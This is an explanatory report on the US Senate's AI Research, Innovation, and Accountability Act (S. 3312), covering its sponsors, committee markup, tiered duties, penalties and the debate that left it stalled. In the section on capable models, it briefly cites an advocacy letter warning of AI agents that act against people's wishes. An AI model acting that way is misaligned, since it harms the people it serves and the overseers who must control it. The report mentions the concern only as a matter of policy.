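# The Thune–Klobuchar AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act and why it stalled

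## What was the bill, and how far did it get?

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) was a United States Senate bill that would have set federal rules for companies whose AI systems make consequential decisions, such as how to run a power grid or who gets a loan. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, led the senators who sponsored it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

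Most of the bill's requirements would have applied to businesses that use AI. They would have had to report to the Commerce Department on their systems and, for the riskiest uses, assess the risks and certify that the systems met federal standards. Large internet platforms would also have had to tell users when they were seeing AI-generated content.

### The setting in 2023 and 2024

Washington's main guide to AI risk in 2023 was the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, had published that January. The framework sets out how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems, and how it can decide who is responsible for them. The bill's sponsors borrowed from it. According to the Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce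 Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), the bill's risk assessments would be consistent with the framework's structure. Unlike the framework, the bill would have required companies running the riskiest systems to carry out these assessments.

On 30 October 2023, sixteen days before the bill was introduced, President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI, which is a president's instruction to the federal government. The order gave agencies many tasks, from writing guidelines to setting rules for their own use of AI, and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In the same week, the administration announced an AI Safety Institute, which became a unit of NIST.

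Meanwhile, Congress was mostly still taking advice. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, held nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, where company executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates briefed senators. In May 2024, he and three colleagues from both parties followed up with a policy roadmap. It listed subjects deserving legislation and called for much more research money, but left the drafting to Senate committees. By then S. 3312, which already contained definitions and duties, had been before the Commerce Committee for six months.

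### The eight sponsors

Thune introduced the bill on 15 November 2023 with Klobuchar, Roger Wicker (Republican, Mississippi), John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado), Ben Ray Luján (Democrat, New Mexico) and Shelley Moore Capito (Republican, West Virginia). All six sat on the Commerce Committee, which would decide whether to advance the bill.

The sponsors described the bill somewhat differently. In the release announcing it, Wicker called it a "light-touch framework" that would keep an overly burdensome approach from crushing the technology, and Thune listed limits on government intervention among its aims. Klobuchar spoke of potential harms and the need for laws to keep up with them, and Luján spoke of corporate accountability. Hickenlooper's statement included both themes. The statements show that the sponsors presented the same bill as a restraint on both regulators and companies, but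 they are weak evidence of what each sponsor would have accepted in a negotiation, because senators write such statements to win their own side's support for a bill.

Tammy Baldwin (Democrat, Wisconsin) and Cynthia Lummis (Republican, Wyoming) joined later, bringing the sponsors to four Republicans and four Democrats. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* lists only the original six, but the official print from December 2024, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), lists all eight under the date of introduction. Baldwin and Lummis appear to have signed on before the committee voted, because ProPublica's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, has no entry later than the bill's introduction and already lists seven cosponsors besides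 Thune. All eight sponsors were on the 27-member Commerce Committee.

### Why Thune wanted a law

Thune explained the bill to the Senate on 28 November 2023, in a speech his office published as prepared for delivery (Office of Senator John Thune, 2023). Much of the speech made arguments that an opponent of AI regulation might make. Thune credited the growth of the American internet industry to the government's light touch and wanted the same for AI. He also said that falling behind China could put the country at a serious military disadvantage.

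The case for legislating anyway was that others had already started to regulate AI. Biden had signed the executive order, and the European Union was pressing ahead with what Thune called a "heavy-handed regulatory regime", so companies would face new rules even if Congress did nothing. Thune thought Congress should set national rules, with votes from both parties, and limit them to the riskiest uses. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier had made this urgent, because the large general-purpose models behind it could do far more than the narrow systems that recommend films.

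Thune had two complaints about the executive order, and they are not equally strong. One was that the order was too broad. He said it empowered agencies to regulate every AI system, down to the algorithm that picks the next film on Netflix, which overstates its reach. The order used a broad definition of AI, but most of its instructions were for the government itself, and its best-known requirement for companies applied only to developers of the most powerful models.

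The other complaint was that a new president can reverse an executive order at will. Thune argued that this uncertainty discourages companies from investing. He had offered his bill as a lasting alternative, but it lapsed seventeen days before Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Thune called the bill "the right first step", said that legislation of this size needed the full committee process, and promised to work for committee action "in the coming months". The committee acted eight months later.

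### In committee

A Senate bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and that the chair largely decides which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, but the key step is the markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on changes to the bill, then vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Chairs rarely schedule a markup for a bill they expect to fail.

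The Senate Commerce Committee marked up S. 3312 on 31 July 2024. Its chair, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had put 33 bills on the agenda, eight of them about AI by her count. Klobuchar moved that the committee approve S. 3312 with a replacement text she and Thune had prepared. A recording published by Forbes shows the committee voting down two Republican amendments, one from Ted Cruz of Texas and one from Eric Schmitt of Missouri, before approving the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) lists the result as "passed by voice vote".

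In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together, the chair declares which side won, and no one records names. The result therefore shows that no senator insisted on a roll call on the bill itself, but not that support was unanimous. Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had argued minutes earlier that the bill was too broad.

The same day, Thune asked Schumer to bring the bill to the floor for a vote as soon as possible (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024).

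### From the committee to the calendar

After the vote on 31 July, S. 3312 was "ordered reported", in Senate terms. A bill is "reported" when the committee files it with the full chamber, which the Congressional Research Service notes may happen some time after the vote. The committee filed this bill 140 days later.

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on what bills would cost, included S. 3312 in a table of bills from the same committee, dated 6 December 2024, rather than in a separate document. *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) estimated that the bill would have no effect on direct spending, meaning spending that needs no annual vote of funds, and would raise no more than $500,000 in extra revenue over ten years, all of it from civil penalties on companies that broke the rules. The office did not estimate what the Commerce Department and other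 agencies would need in their annual budgets to carry out the bill, so the estimate does not show that the bill would have cost nothing.

Federal law requires the office to say whether a bill's mandates would cost the private sector more than a set threshold, which was $200 million a year in 2024. The office could not say whether the certification requirement would exceed it, because the standards that companies would have to meet did not exist yet. It expected the reporting and disclosure requirements to add little cost. S. 3312 was the only AI bill in the table that imposed any private-sector mandate. Cruz made a similar point at the markup, saying that no other AI bill on the agenda contemplated mandatory standards and certifications.

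Cantwell reported the bill on 18 December 2024. The official print adds "legislative day, December 16" because a Senate legislative day continues through overnight recesses until the chamber next adjourns. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* lists the bill as reported "with an amendment in the nature of a substitute", which means the committee proposed to replace everything after the opening formula with a new text. It also lists the bill as reported "without written report". Committees often file a report to explain a bill's provisions and the committee's changes. Without one, readers have to compare the two texts to see what the committee changed.

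In this report, the introduced text is the bill as Thune filed it on 15 November 2023, and the reported text is the replacement that the committee adopted at the markup and that appeared in print on 18 December 2024. The bill goes by two names because the year in its title changed, as shown in GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), the government's catalogue entry for the reported text. A committee can only recommend amendments, and the full Senate never adopted this one, so the reported text never formally became the Senate's bill.

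### No floor vote

The bill went onto the Senate's Legislative Calendar as No. 723 on the day Cantwell reported it. The calendar lists bills that the Senate may take up, but many of them never reach the floor.

A bill can leave the list in two ways. The quicker way is unanimous consent, in which a senator, usually the majority leader, asks the chamber to take up or pass the bill, and the chamber does so if no senator objects. Often the leader does not ask, because a senator has already warned that they will object. Senators call this warning a "hold".

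The slow way to pass a bill is to hold a vote on it. The majority leader moves to take up the bill, and because Senate rules put no general limit on debate, opponents can keep talking. To cut them off, supporters must file a cloture motion with at least 16 signatures, wait two days of session, and then win the votes of three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60. Up to 30 more hours of consideration may follow. Supporters may have to do this once to bring the bill up and again to finish it. Cantwell reported S. 3312 sixteen days before the new Congress, with Christmas in between, so unanimous consent was the only realistic way to pass the bill on its own.

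S. 3312 passed its committee markup but did not receive a vote of the full Senate. Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, a tracking page last updated in February 2025, shows no votes in either chamber, and its last entry is the bill's placement on the calendar.

Even if the Senate had passed the bill, the House would have had to pass identical text before it could go to the president. Members often speed this up by introducing the same proposal in both chambers at once, but nobody seems to have done so here. LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, another tracking page, reports no companion bill. It lists a House measure with a similar name, the AI Accountability Act (H.R. 3369), only as a related bill. A commercial tracker can miss things, so this is good evidence but not proof. If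 the page is right, House members would have had to start from whatever the Senate sent them.

S. 3312 expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. A bill remains active only until the final session of its two-year Congress adjourns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016). Committee approval does not carry over to the next Congress. The Office of Senator Bingaman's *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010) told constituents that unfinished bills "are considered dead" unless someone reintroduces them.

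## What would the bill have required?

The official Senate print contains two versions of the bill, with the introduced text struck through and the reported text after it in italics. They share a structure and much of their wording. The reported text matters more because senators would most likely have worked from it if the bill had reached the floor.

In his speech in the Congressional Record (2023), Thune divided the bill into two parts, transparency for consumers and a tiered framework for overseeing the highest-impact uses of AI. Dozens of narrower AI bills were already before Congress, but Holly Fechner and colleagues at the law firm Covington thought this was one of the first with specific text for regulating AI testing and use across industries.

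### Which systems the bill covered

The reported text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition would cover spam filters as well as chatbots. But most of the duties on companies applied only to two tiers of systems.

The top tier was the critical-impact AI system. A system could belong here if someone used it, or intended to use it, to make decisions, or to assist or largely replace a human decision-maker, in one of these areas:

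- collecting or analysing biometric data, such as face scans, to identify people without their consent
- directly managing critical infrastructure for transport, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, water or hazardous materials
- criminal justice, where a government or its contractor is acting

The lower tier, high-impact AI systems, covered systems deployed specifically to decide who gets housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, insurance or government services, or to largely replace human judgement in those decisions. This definition left out systems that only assist a person, so software that gives a loan officer a score to consider might fall into neither tier, even though software that recommends settings to a grid operator could fall into the top one.

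A system qualified only if it had a listed use and also either posed a "significant risk" to safety or violated constitutional rights. For high-impact systems, violating rights under federal law also counted. Significant risk meant a risk of severe, intense or long-lasting harm to individuals, or a high probability of substantial harm. The bill had no procedure for the Commerce Department to sort systems into tiers, so each company would first have had to classify its own system. The bill exempted systems solely for the use of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

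S. 3312 would have assigned AI systems to its two tiers according to their use, regardless of their capability or the computing power used to train them. A general-purpose model of any size would have stayed outside both tiers until someone put it to a listed use. Biden's executive order had instead used a computing threshold to decide which developers must report to the government.

### Deployers and developers

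The bill placed most duties on the deployer, the organisation that used or operated a system for itself or for others. An organisation also became a deployer if it substantially modified a system or trained it on new data. The developer was the organisation that first built or owned the system and supplied it as a baseline model. A company that was both developer and deployer had both sets of duties.

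Customers could often avoid the duties by qualifying as "end users". If an employer bought a hiring tool from a vendor that had filed the required report, and used it without substantial changes, the vendor would be the deployer and the employer would have no obligations to Commerce.

Developers' main duty would have been to give deployers the information that deployers reasonably needed to comply. This would have included the size and type of the training data, any copyrighted or personal material in it, the model's architecture, its known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. The bill would have applied to makers of general-purpose models through this duty, once they agreed to supply a deployer in either tier.

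The top-tier duties would have applied only to non-governmental deployers. A police department would not have had to assess its own face-recognition system, although a private contractor running the same system might have. The rules for high-impact systems had no such exception, and the committee had added government services to that tier. The Congressional Budget Office nevertheless found no mandates on state, local or tribal governments in the bill, so it evidently read those rules as applying only to private organisations too.

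### Notices, reports and agency plans

An online platform that used generative AI to produce content would have had to tell its users so, clearly and before they interacted with that content. Users could have chosen to see the notice only the first time. The rule would have covered sites and apps built mainly around user-generated content, such as social networks, starting 180 days after enactment. It concerned only the platform's own AI, so a platform would not have had to label a fake photograph that a user made elsewhere and uploaded.

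The bill would have required NIST to study ways to show where content came from, such as watermarks and metadata, and to run a pilot programme at no more than two federal agencies. It would also have expanded NIST's remit to include best practices for recognising AI-generated media and methods for detecting and mitigating anomalous behaviour in AI systems.

Deployers of high-impact systems would have had to send Commerce a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards, with an update if the system's purpose or type of data changed materially. The report would have had to explain the system's purpose, its expected costs and benefits, and how the company measured and addressed its risks. DLA Piper's *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023) suggested that these reporting rules might have the bill's largest effect, because far more systems would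 be high-impact than critical-impact. The public might not have learned much from the reports, since the bill let companies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information and did not require Commerce to publish the reports.

The bill would also have given NIST a year to write guidelines for overseeing high-impact systems, based on its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Fourteen named departments, from Agriculture to Veterans Affairs, would have had until two years after enactment to write oversight plans that followed the guidelines. They would have reported their progress to the White House budget office. The bill did not name the independent agencies that police lending and hiring, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but it would have let the Commerce Secretary add other agencies.

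### Assessment and certification

Deployers of critical-impact systems would have had to carry out a risk assessment at least 30 days before deploying a system or making it publicly available, and update it at least every two years. (DLA Piper's summary mistakenly gives the deadline as within 30 days of release.) The assessment would have covered much the same subjects as a transparency report, but deployers would also have had to show that they were addressing each subject through a documented process of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV).

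The company would then have had 90 days from completing the assessment to send Commerce a report outlining it. The Secretary could have asked for more information, but could not have used the report or the answers to stop the company from releasing the system to the public.

Certification would have come later, because it depended on TEVV standards that Commerce had not yet written. The department would have had 180 days to set up an advisory committee of up to 15 people, including representatives of AI companies, universities, consumers and technology workers' unions. It would have had a year to produce a three-year certification plan. Commerce could not have issued any standard until it had sent this plan to the committee and Congress, and each standard would have needed committee review and public comment. The bill required the Secretary to issue standards but set no deadline for the first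 one.

A new standard would normally have taken effect between 180 days and one year after Commerce issued it, though the Secretary could choose a different date for good cause. If Commerce took the full year to complete its plan and issued a standard the same day, the standard would have bound companies no earlier than about 18 months after enactment under the normal timeline.

Senator John Thune's office described a five-year plan in July 2024, but both texts specify three years. GZERO Media had also reported a five-year plan in November 2023, citing an overview from the lawmakers, so the figure may have come from an earlier draft.

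Once a standard was in force, the deployer would have certified to Commerce that its system complied, with no requirement for an outside audit or government inspection. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the senators preferred self-certification to licensing because they expected it to create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government. A company could not have certified a system if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be materially false or misleading. Commerce's plan also had to include "a mechanism for determining compliance", which might have let the department add outside checks later.

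### Penalties

The bill would generally have given companies a chance to fix a problem before Commerce punished them. A platform that failed to give notice, or a high-impact deployer that failed to file its report, would have had 15 days to fix the failure after Commerce notified it. A critical-impact deployer that broke a TEVV standard would have had to tell Commerce, correct the fault and explain within ten days what it had done.

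If the response was inadequate, Commerce could fine a deployer in either tier for each violation. The fine was the greater of a sum up to $300,000 and twice the value of the AI product deployed. The Congressional Budget Office evidently expected Commerce to collect very few fines, since it estimated that the bill would raise at most $500,000 over ten years, and a single fine over a product worth more than $250,000 would have exceeded that.

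For an intentional violation, the Secretary could also ban the company from deploying systems in the two tiers. The Attorney General could go to court to collect a fine or to stop a violation of the certification rules.

The drafting left two gaps in enforcement. The clause on fines named only deployers in the two tiers, so it is unclear how Commerce could have fined a social network that hid its use of generative AI but deployed no system in either tier. The reported text also required the Secretary to act against a critical-impact developer that broke the rules, but because the clause on fines omitted developers, the only clear means was a court order under the certification section.

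### An example: AI on the power grid

Suppose the bill had become law on 1 January 2025, and a privately owned electricity company planned to let an AI system control part of its grid from 1 October that year. The company is a deployer under the bill because it has trained a developer's model on its own grid data. The system is critical-impact because the Homeland Security Secretary has classified the grid as critical infrastructure and a blackout could cause severe harm. The duties described below would not have applied to a city-owned utility with the same system.

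The company must finish its assessment by 1 September, using information the developer has to supply. Its report to Commerce is due 90 days later, on 30 November. By then the system could have been running the grid for 60 days.

If the report described a serious risk of failure, the Secretary could have asked questions. The bill's clause against blocking systems arguably would not have covered a grid control system, because it refers to systems a company makes "available to the public". Even so, no other clause would have let the Secretary halt the system because of what the report contained. The company would have met the law's requirements at this stage by assessing the risk and reporting it.

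If Commerce issued a relevant standard on 1 January 2026, the standard would normally take effect no earlier than about 1 July. The company would then have to certify its system, which would have been running for nine months. If the system was worth $4 million and the company neither met the standard nor fixed the problem, the fine could be $8 million. Commerce could order the company to correct the fault, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the violation. The Secretary could still ban deployment only with proof that the company broke the rules intentionally.

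### What the committee changed

The committee's replacement text broadened the bill in some places and narrowed it in others.

| Subject | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk | Severity, intensity, probability and duration in combination | Severe, intense or long-lasting harm, or a high probability of substantial harm |
| Harm to rights | Significant risk to constitutional rights | Violation of constitutional rights or, for high-impact systems, of rights under federal law |
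| Infrastructure | All critical infrastructure, plus space-based infrastructure | Six listed kinds |
| High-impact systems | Specifically developed to make the listed decisions | Specifically deployed to make them |
| Platform notice | Most public websites and apps, except small operators | Sites and apps mainly for user-generated content, whatever their size |
| Risk assessment | Before a system becomes publicly available | Before deployment or public availability |
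| Trustworthy AI | Includes "fair with harmful bias managed" | Includes respect for constitutional rights and compliance with federal law |
| NIST's advice to agencies | Agencies may refuse it if they give reasons | Agencies must follow it in their oversight plans |
| Investigations | No express power | Commerce may investigate, including after a third party's complaint |
| Rules from other agencies | Commerce must remove duplicate requirements | High-impact companies that follow another agency's risk rules count as compliant |
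| Alternative to the $300,000 fine | Twice the value of the transaction | Twice the value of the product |

The new definition of significant risk would have made a difference for infrastructure. A grid failure may be very unlikely but catastrophic, and under the introduced text an operator could have argued that the risk from its system was too improbable to count. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), from a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had pointed this out in May and asked for any one of the factors to be enough. The grid company in the example would have had another way to avoid coverage under the introduced text, because it planned to use its system internally and not make it publicly available.

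The reported text was narrower on rights. A system that merely endangered constitutional rights no longer qualified. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private company can rarely violate it. The committee largely solved this problem for lenders and employers by adding a reference to federal law, since federal discrimination statutes apply to them. It did not add that reference to the top tier, where private operators would have qualified mainly through risks to safety.

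Replacing "developed" with "deployed" made it clearer that the bill covered general-purpose models. Under the introduced text, a lender that used a chatbot model to approve loans could have argued that nobody had developed the model for that purpose. The reported text made the lender's own use the deciding factor. The committee also removed a passing reference to a "critical-impact foundation model", which the introduced text never defined.

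The words about fairness came from NIST's framework, which lists managing harmful bias among the traits of trustworthy AI. Companies would still have had to explain how they complied with federal laws against discrimination, but would no longer have had to explain how they managed harmful but legal bias.

The rule on other agencies' requirements could have excused many companies from filing transparency reports. Banks, for example, already had guidance from their regulators on managing the risks of the models they use. The introduced text would have required Commerce to work with other agencies each year to identify overlapping requirements. The reported text would have required Commerce to treat a company that followed such guidance as compliant with the whole section on high-impact systems. Critical-impact systems had no equivalent exemption.

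### What neither text contained

Neither text had a preemption clause to displace state laws on the same subject, so states could have kept their own AI rules and passed stricter ones, except where those rules conflicted with the federal law. This fits poorly with Thune's call for a single national approach.

The bill did not give individuals a right to sue. Someone who lost a job or a loan because a company ignored the rules could have complained to Commerce, but enforcement would have been up to the department and the Attorney General. The bill also authorised no money for the new work, so Commerce would have had to write standards, read reports and investigate complaints with whatever funds Congress gave it through the annual budget.

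The bill would have changed the law. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, an article from the law firm Mintz, wrongly grouped S. 3312 with eight other bills that only authorised studies, coordination and training materials, and found a substantive legal change only in a bill against intimate deepfakes. But the article's own summary of S. 3312 listed disclosure and reporting obligations, and the Congressional Budget Office later identified mandates on private companies in the bill.

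## Who supported the bill, who objected, and how well do the objections hold?

Some of the earliest support for S. 3312 came from companies and think tanks that wanted light regulation and feared something stricter. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a new AI agency, licences for high-powered systems and more legal liability for developers. That month, IBM's AI policy executive, Ryan Hagemann, praised Thune's unpublished bill in Politico's *Top GOP senator teams up with key Dem on ‘light-touch’ AI bill*, saying it struck "a very moderate balance" between licensing and leaving AI alone.

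### Endorsements

Sen. John Thune's office published four statements about the bill in a handout, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, said the bill would ensure a level playing field between proprietary AI and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Two fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expected AI to affect almost every part of the economy and wanted structures to ensure people deployed it carefully.

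The other two statements were more reserved. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the risk-based approach but asked lawmakers to define high-risk AI by its use, not its sector. The bill mostly did this already. A utility's software for running the power grid could fall into the top tier, but its payroll software would not. Oxman also wanted consumers to remain free to use platforms with AI. The introduced text had technically banned platforms from using generative AI unless they told users, and the committee replaced this with a simple disclosure requirement.

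China Tech Threat, an advocacy group, praised the committee's work and looked forward to working with the sponsors, but did not say it supported the bill. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill from Thune, Capito, Wicker ramps up AI innovation, accountability* nevertheless listed the group as an endorser, along with the American Enterprise Institute as a whole.

Other supporters liked the bill for different reasons. The Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, praised it for targeting AI narrowly and putting transparency first in high-risk settings. In *Bipartisan AI Bill Shows Growing Consensus on Countering Bias* (2023), the business software trade association BSA welcomed duties for both developers and users of AI as a step against discrimination. BSA's reason fits the reported text less well because the committee removed the words about managing harmful bias.

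Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the bill qualified support. The institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* (December 2023) called it a possible basis for a workable compromise but listed several problems with it. According to the institute's *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth*, Thierer later told a congressional hearing that the bill's main strength was its use of NIST's framework, which already had wide agreement.

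All of these statements came before the committee rewrote the bill. On the day of the markup, *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the approval of S. 3312 and three other bills. It said the package added safeguards without hindering innovation and urged the full Senate to pass all four.

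### Support for other AI bills

Another bill from the same markup had much more support from the technology industry than S. 3312. The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), led by Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. Cantwell told the committee that it placed no new requirements on companies. More than 45 technology organisations backed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it.

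Two large trade groups left S. 3312 off their lists of favoured bills. TechNet, which represents technology executives, endorsed seven AI bills, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) endorsed seven from the markup alone. SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (October 2024) recommended passing 19 bills or pairs of matching bills by the end of that year. Most would have supported research, training or voluntary standards, though SIIA also backed a few binding rules, such as disclaimers on AI-generated election advertisements.

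SIIA did not oppose S. 3312 either. The only bill it warned against in its letter concerned export controls. These lists show that S. 3312 was not a priority for the two groups, but not why.

Even the Center for AI Policy left S. 3312 out of the letter it sent congressional leaders that November with SIIA, the Future of Life Institute and eight other groups. In SIIA's *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024), the groups asked Congress to finish three sets of AI bills before the session ended. Committees in both chambers had approved a version of each. S. 3312 apparently had no House companion, so the groups may have left it out because it had less chance of passing in time.

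### Cruz's case

Ted Cruz opened the markup with a general argument against AI regulation, without naming S. 3312. In the prepared text, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz said AI laws should be "incremental and targeted", existential dangers from AI were "all theoretical", and regulation would handicap American companies against China. He offered the Take It Down Act, his bill with Klobuchar against fake explicit images of real people, as a model.

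Cruz credited light regulation of the internet with making the US economy almost 50% larger than the European Union's within three decades. That comparison also depends on exchange rates and on Britain's departure from the EU. Cruz accused large AI companies of exaggerating their products' dangers to win rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. That accusation had little to do with S. 3312, which set rules for uses such as lending and running power grids and did not depend on any claim that AI might destroy humanity.

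Later in the Forbes recording, Cruz objected to S. 3312 itself. He said that hospitals, banks and colleges using AI would have to answer to Commerce as well as their existing regulators, which would raise the price of essential services. He also said that mandatory standards would favour large companies that could afford to comply, and that the bill could help the Biden administration censor speech. He wanted to limit enforcement to critical infrastructure.

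Thune replied that the bill excluded companies already subject to similar rules from another agency and that he had worked with Cruz to improve this exclusion. Other companies in the lower tier would only have to send Commerce a report on how they managed risk, without handing over data or sensitive information. Klobuchar called the bill "narrowly tailored".

Thune had the better argument about duplicate regulation in the case of banks, which could have relied on their regulators' existing guidance. A college that used AI to choose applicants might have had no such guidance, but if it had bought the system from a vendor, it could often have avoided duties to Commerce because it would have been an end user. Electricity companies have their own regulators, but they could not have used the exclusion for existing guidance because it applied only to the lower tier. Cruz's proposal would also have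 kept enforcement for these companies.

Cruz's objection about small companies holds up better. Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023) reported that a July 2023 draft exempted smaller platforms, which it suggested could ease worries about the cost of certification. The bill as introduced exempted them only from the duty to tell users about generative AI, and the committee then removed that exemption. Neither version exempted small companies from the duties in the two tiers.

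The censorship charge was weak because nothing in the bill let Commerce order anyone to remove or change speech. A more plausible worry was that an administration could promote its own priorities through NIST's guidelines, which the reported text would have required agencies to follow.

### Regulating before anyone had shown harm

R Street quoted an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, who thought the bill was "jumping the gun". She argued that Congress was rushing to set AI standards before it understood what different sectors needed. She also objected that the bill's top tier applied a method from defence too broadly in other sectors. The center did praise another AI bill, which relied on voluntary standards, in *Congress Should Pass the Bipartisan Future of AI Innovation Act* (Castro and Omaar, 2024).

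R Street was only partly right about defence. It noted that the Defense Department had endorsed the testing method, but NIST also promoted the method in its framework, which is for civilian as well as military use.

Thune had already answered the complaint about haste in his November 2023 speech, saying the bill would not impose rules before it was clear what needed regulating. According to a July 2024 summary from the Office of Senator John Thune, Commerce's plan would have needed a way to judge whether standards were necessary and whether an existing international standard would do. The bill as introduced (U.S. Senate, 2024) would also have barred Commerce from enforcing certification before issuing the relevant standard. It would have allowed temporary exemptions for companies developing or testing features at least as safe and secure as the standard required.

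These safeguards answer the objection reasonably well for certification, although the bill directed the Secretary to issue standards. The objection still applies to risk assessments and transparency reports, which companies would have had to produce without any finding that their kind of system had caused harm.

The sponsors could have helped their case with better examples. When Cruz called the dangers theoretical, Cantwell replied that companies were already using personal data to raise prices, and said Uber had charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Klobuchar mentioned a fake robocall in Biden's voice that told people not to vote. The bill would not have covered the fares or the robocall. It would have covered some of the systems that decide who gets credit. Klobuchar had told Politico that rules for such systems could not wait, but she gave no example there of a person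 they had harmed.

### Trusting companies to certify themselves

A reader of the bill's text could also raise the opposite objection, that it relied too much on companies' self-certification. Under a licensing regime like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, a regulator could refuse to license a dangerous AI system before it caused damage.

Thune told Politico that the bill had other safeguards "in addition to self-certification". In the reported text, these included Commerce's powers to investigate and fine companies.

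R Street worried that Commerce could become a licensing authority in practice if it kept adding certification requirements and threatening fines under vague provisions. The reported text limited this risk for standards by requiring public comment and advisory committee review before Commerce could issue them.

Self-certification can work if someone checks the certificates. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but a federal agency buys and tests some of them and can order recalls. The standards also set measurable tests, such as how well a car protects a dummy in a crash. Commerce would have had to develop comparable tests for AI, and the bill gave it no money to do so or to check companies' results.

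Consumer advocate J.B. Branch of Public Citizen raised the same problem about a later AI bill, saying in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that its measures would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce them. The criticism also applies to S. 3312. Its penalties looked large, but Commerce would have depended heavily on companies to report their own failures and on outsiders to complain.

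### Leaving out the most capable models

The bill has another weakness because it regulates AI by use. A general-purpose model might help someone hack a hospital or design a biological weapon, but this ability alone would not have put it in either tier. In their November 2024 letter, the Center for AI Policy and others warned about hacking, bioweapons and AI agents that act against people's wishes.

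Thune, by contrast, told the Senate that the bill's tiers responded "directly and narrowly" to the recent leap in the capabilities of large general-purpose models. But the tiers covered such a model only when someone used it for a listed decision. Another part of the bill would have had NIST research unexpected behaviour in AI systems, but it placed no duty on the companies building them.

There is a good argument for regulating AI by use. A model that is harmless in a writing assistant can be dangerous in a power station, and the company running the power station knows more about that danger than the model's developer does. On the same day, the committee also approved S. 4178, which would have made the AI Safety Institute permanent. The institute was meant to test the most advanced models, but its guidelines were voluntary, so neither bill would have required developers to test a model for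 dangerous abilities before releasing it.

The Center for AI Policy later drafted its own legislation, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which did start with the AI models themselves. The group says the act would apply only to the largest general-purpose systems and exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. It had still welcomed S. 3312 as part of a package it considered a good start.

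R Street had a different concern about open-source models, which was that so many people change them that it might be unclear who had to comply. The reported text partly settled this by counting anyone who substantially modified a system as a deployer. But a developer had to give information only to deployers it had agreed to supply. Someone who posted a model online might have made no such agreement, so a hospital that downloaded the model could have needed information that nobody had to provide.

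### Adding to state rules

Thierer also pointed out that the bill would not have preempted state and local AI rules. Some industry groups already wanted preemption because the number of these rules was growing. Without preemption, companies would have had to follow the new federal rules as well as those of each state where they operated.

This became a practical problem before the markup, when Colorado passed a law in May 2024 requiring companies to assess the AI systems they use for important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans and housing. A company selling a hiring system there could have needed both an assessment under Colorado's law and a transparency report for the Commerce Department. Some of the work would have overlapped, because the Colorado law also referred companies to NIST's framework, but the company would still have faced two sets of deadlines and penalties.

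The objection is therefore sound as a complaint about cost. But if S. 3312 had displaced state laws, people in Colorado could have lost protections against discrimination by AI systems in exchange for a federal law that mostly required companies to report to the Commerce Department.

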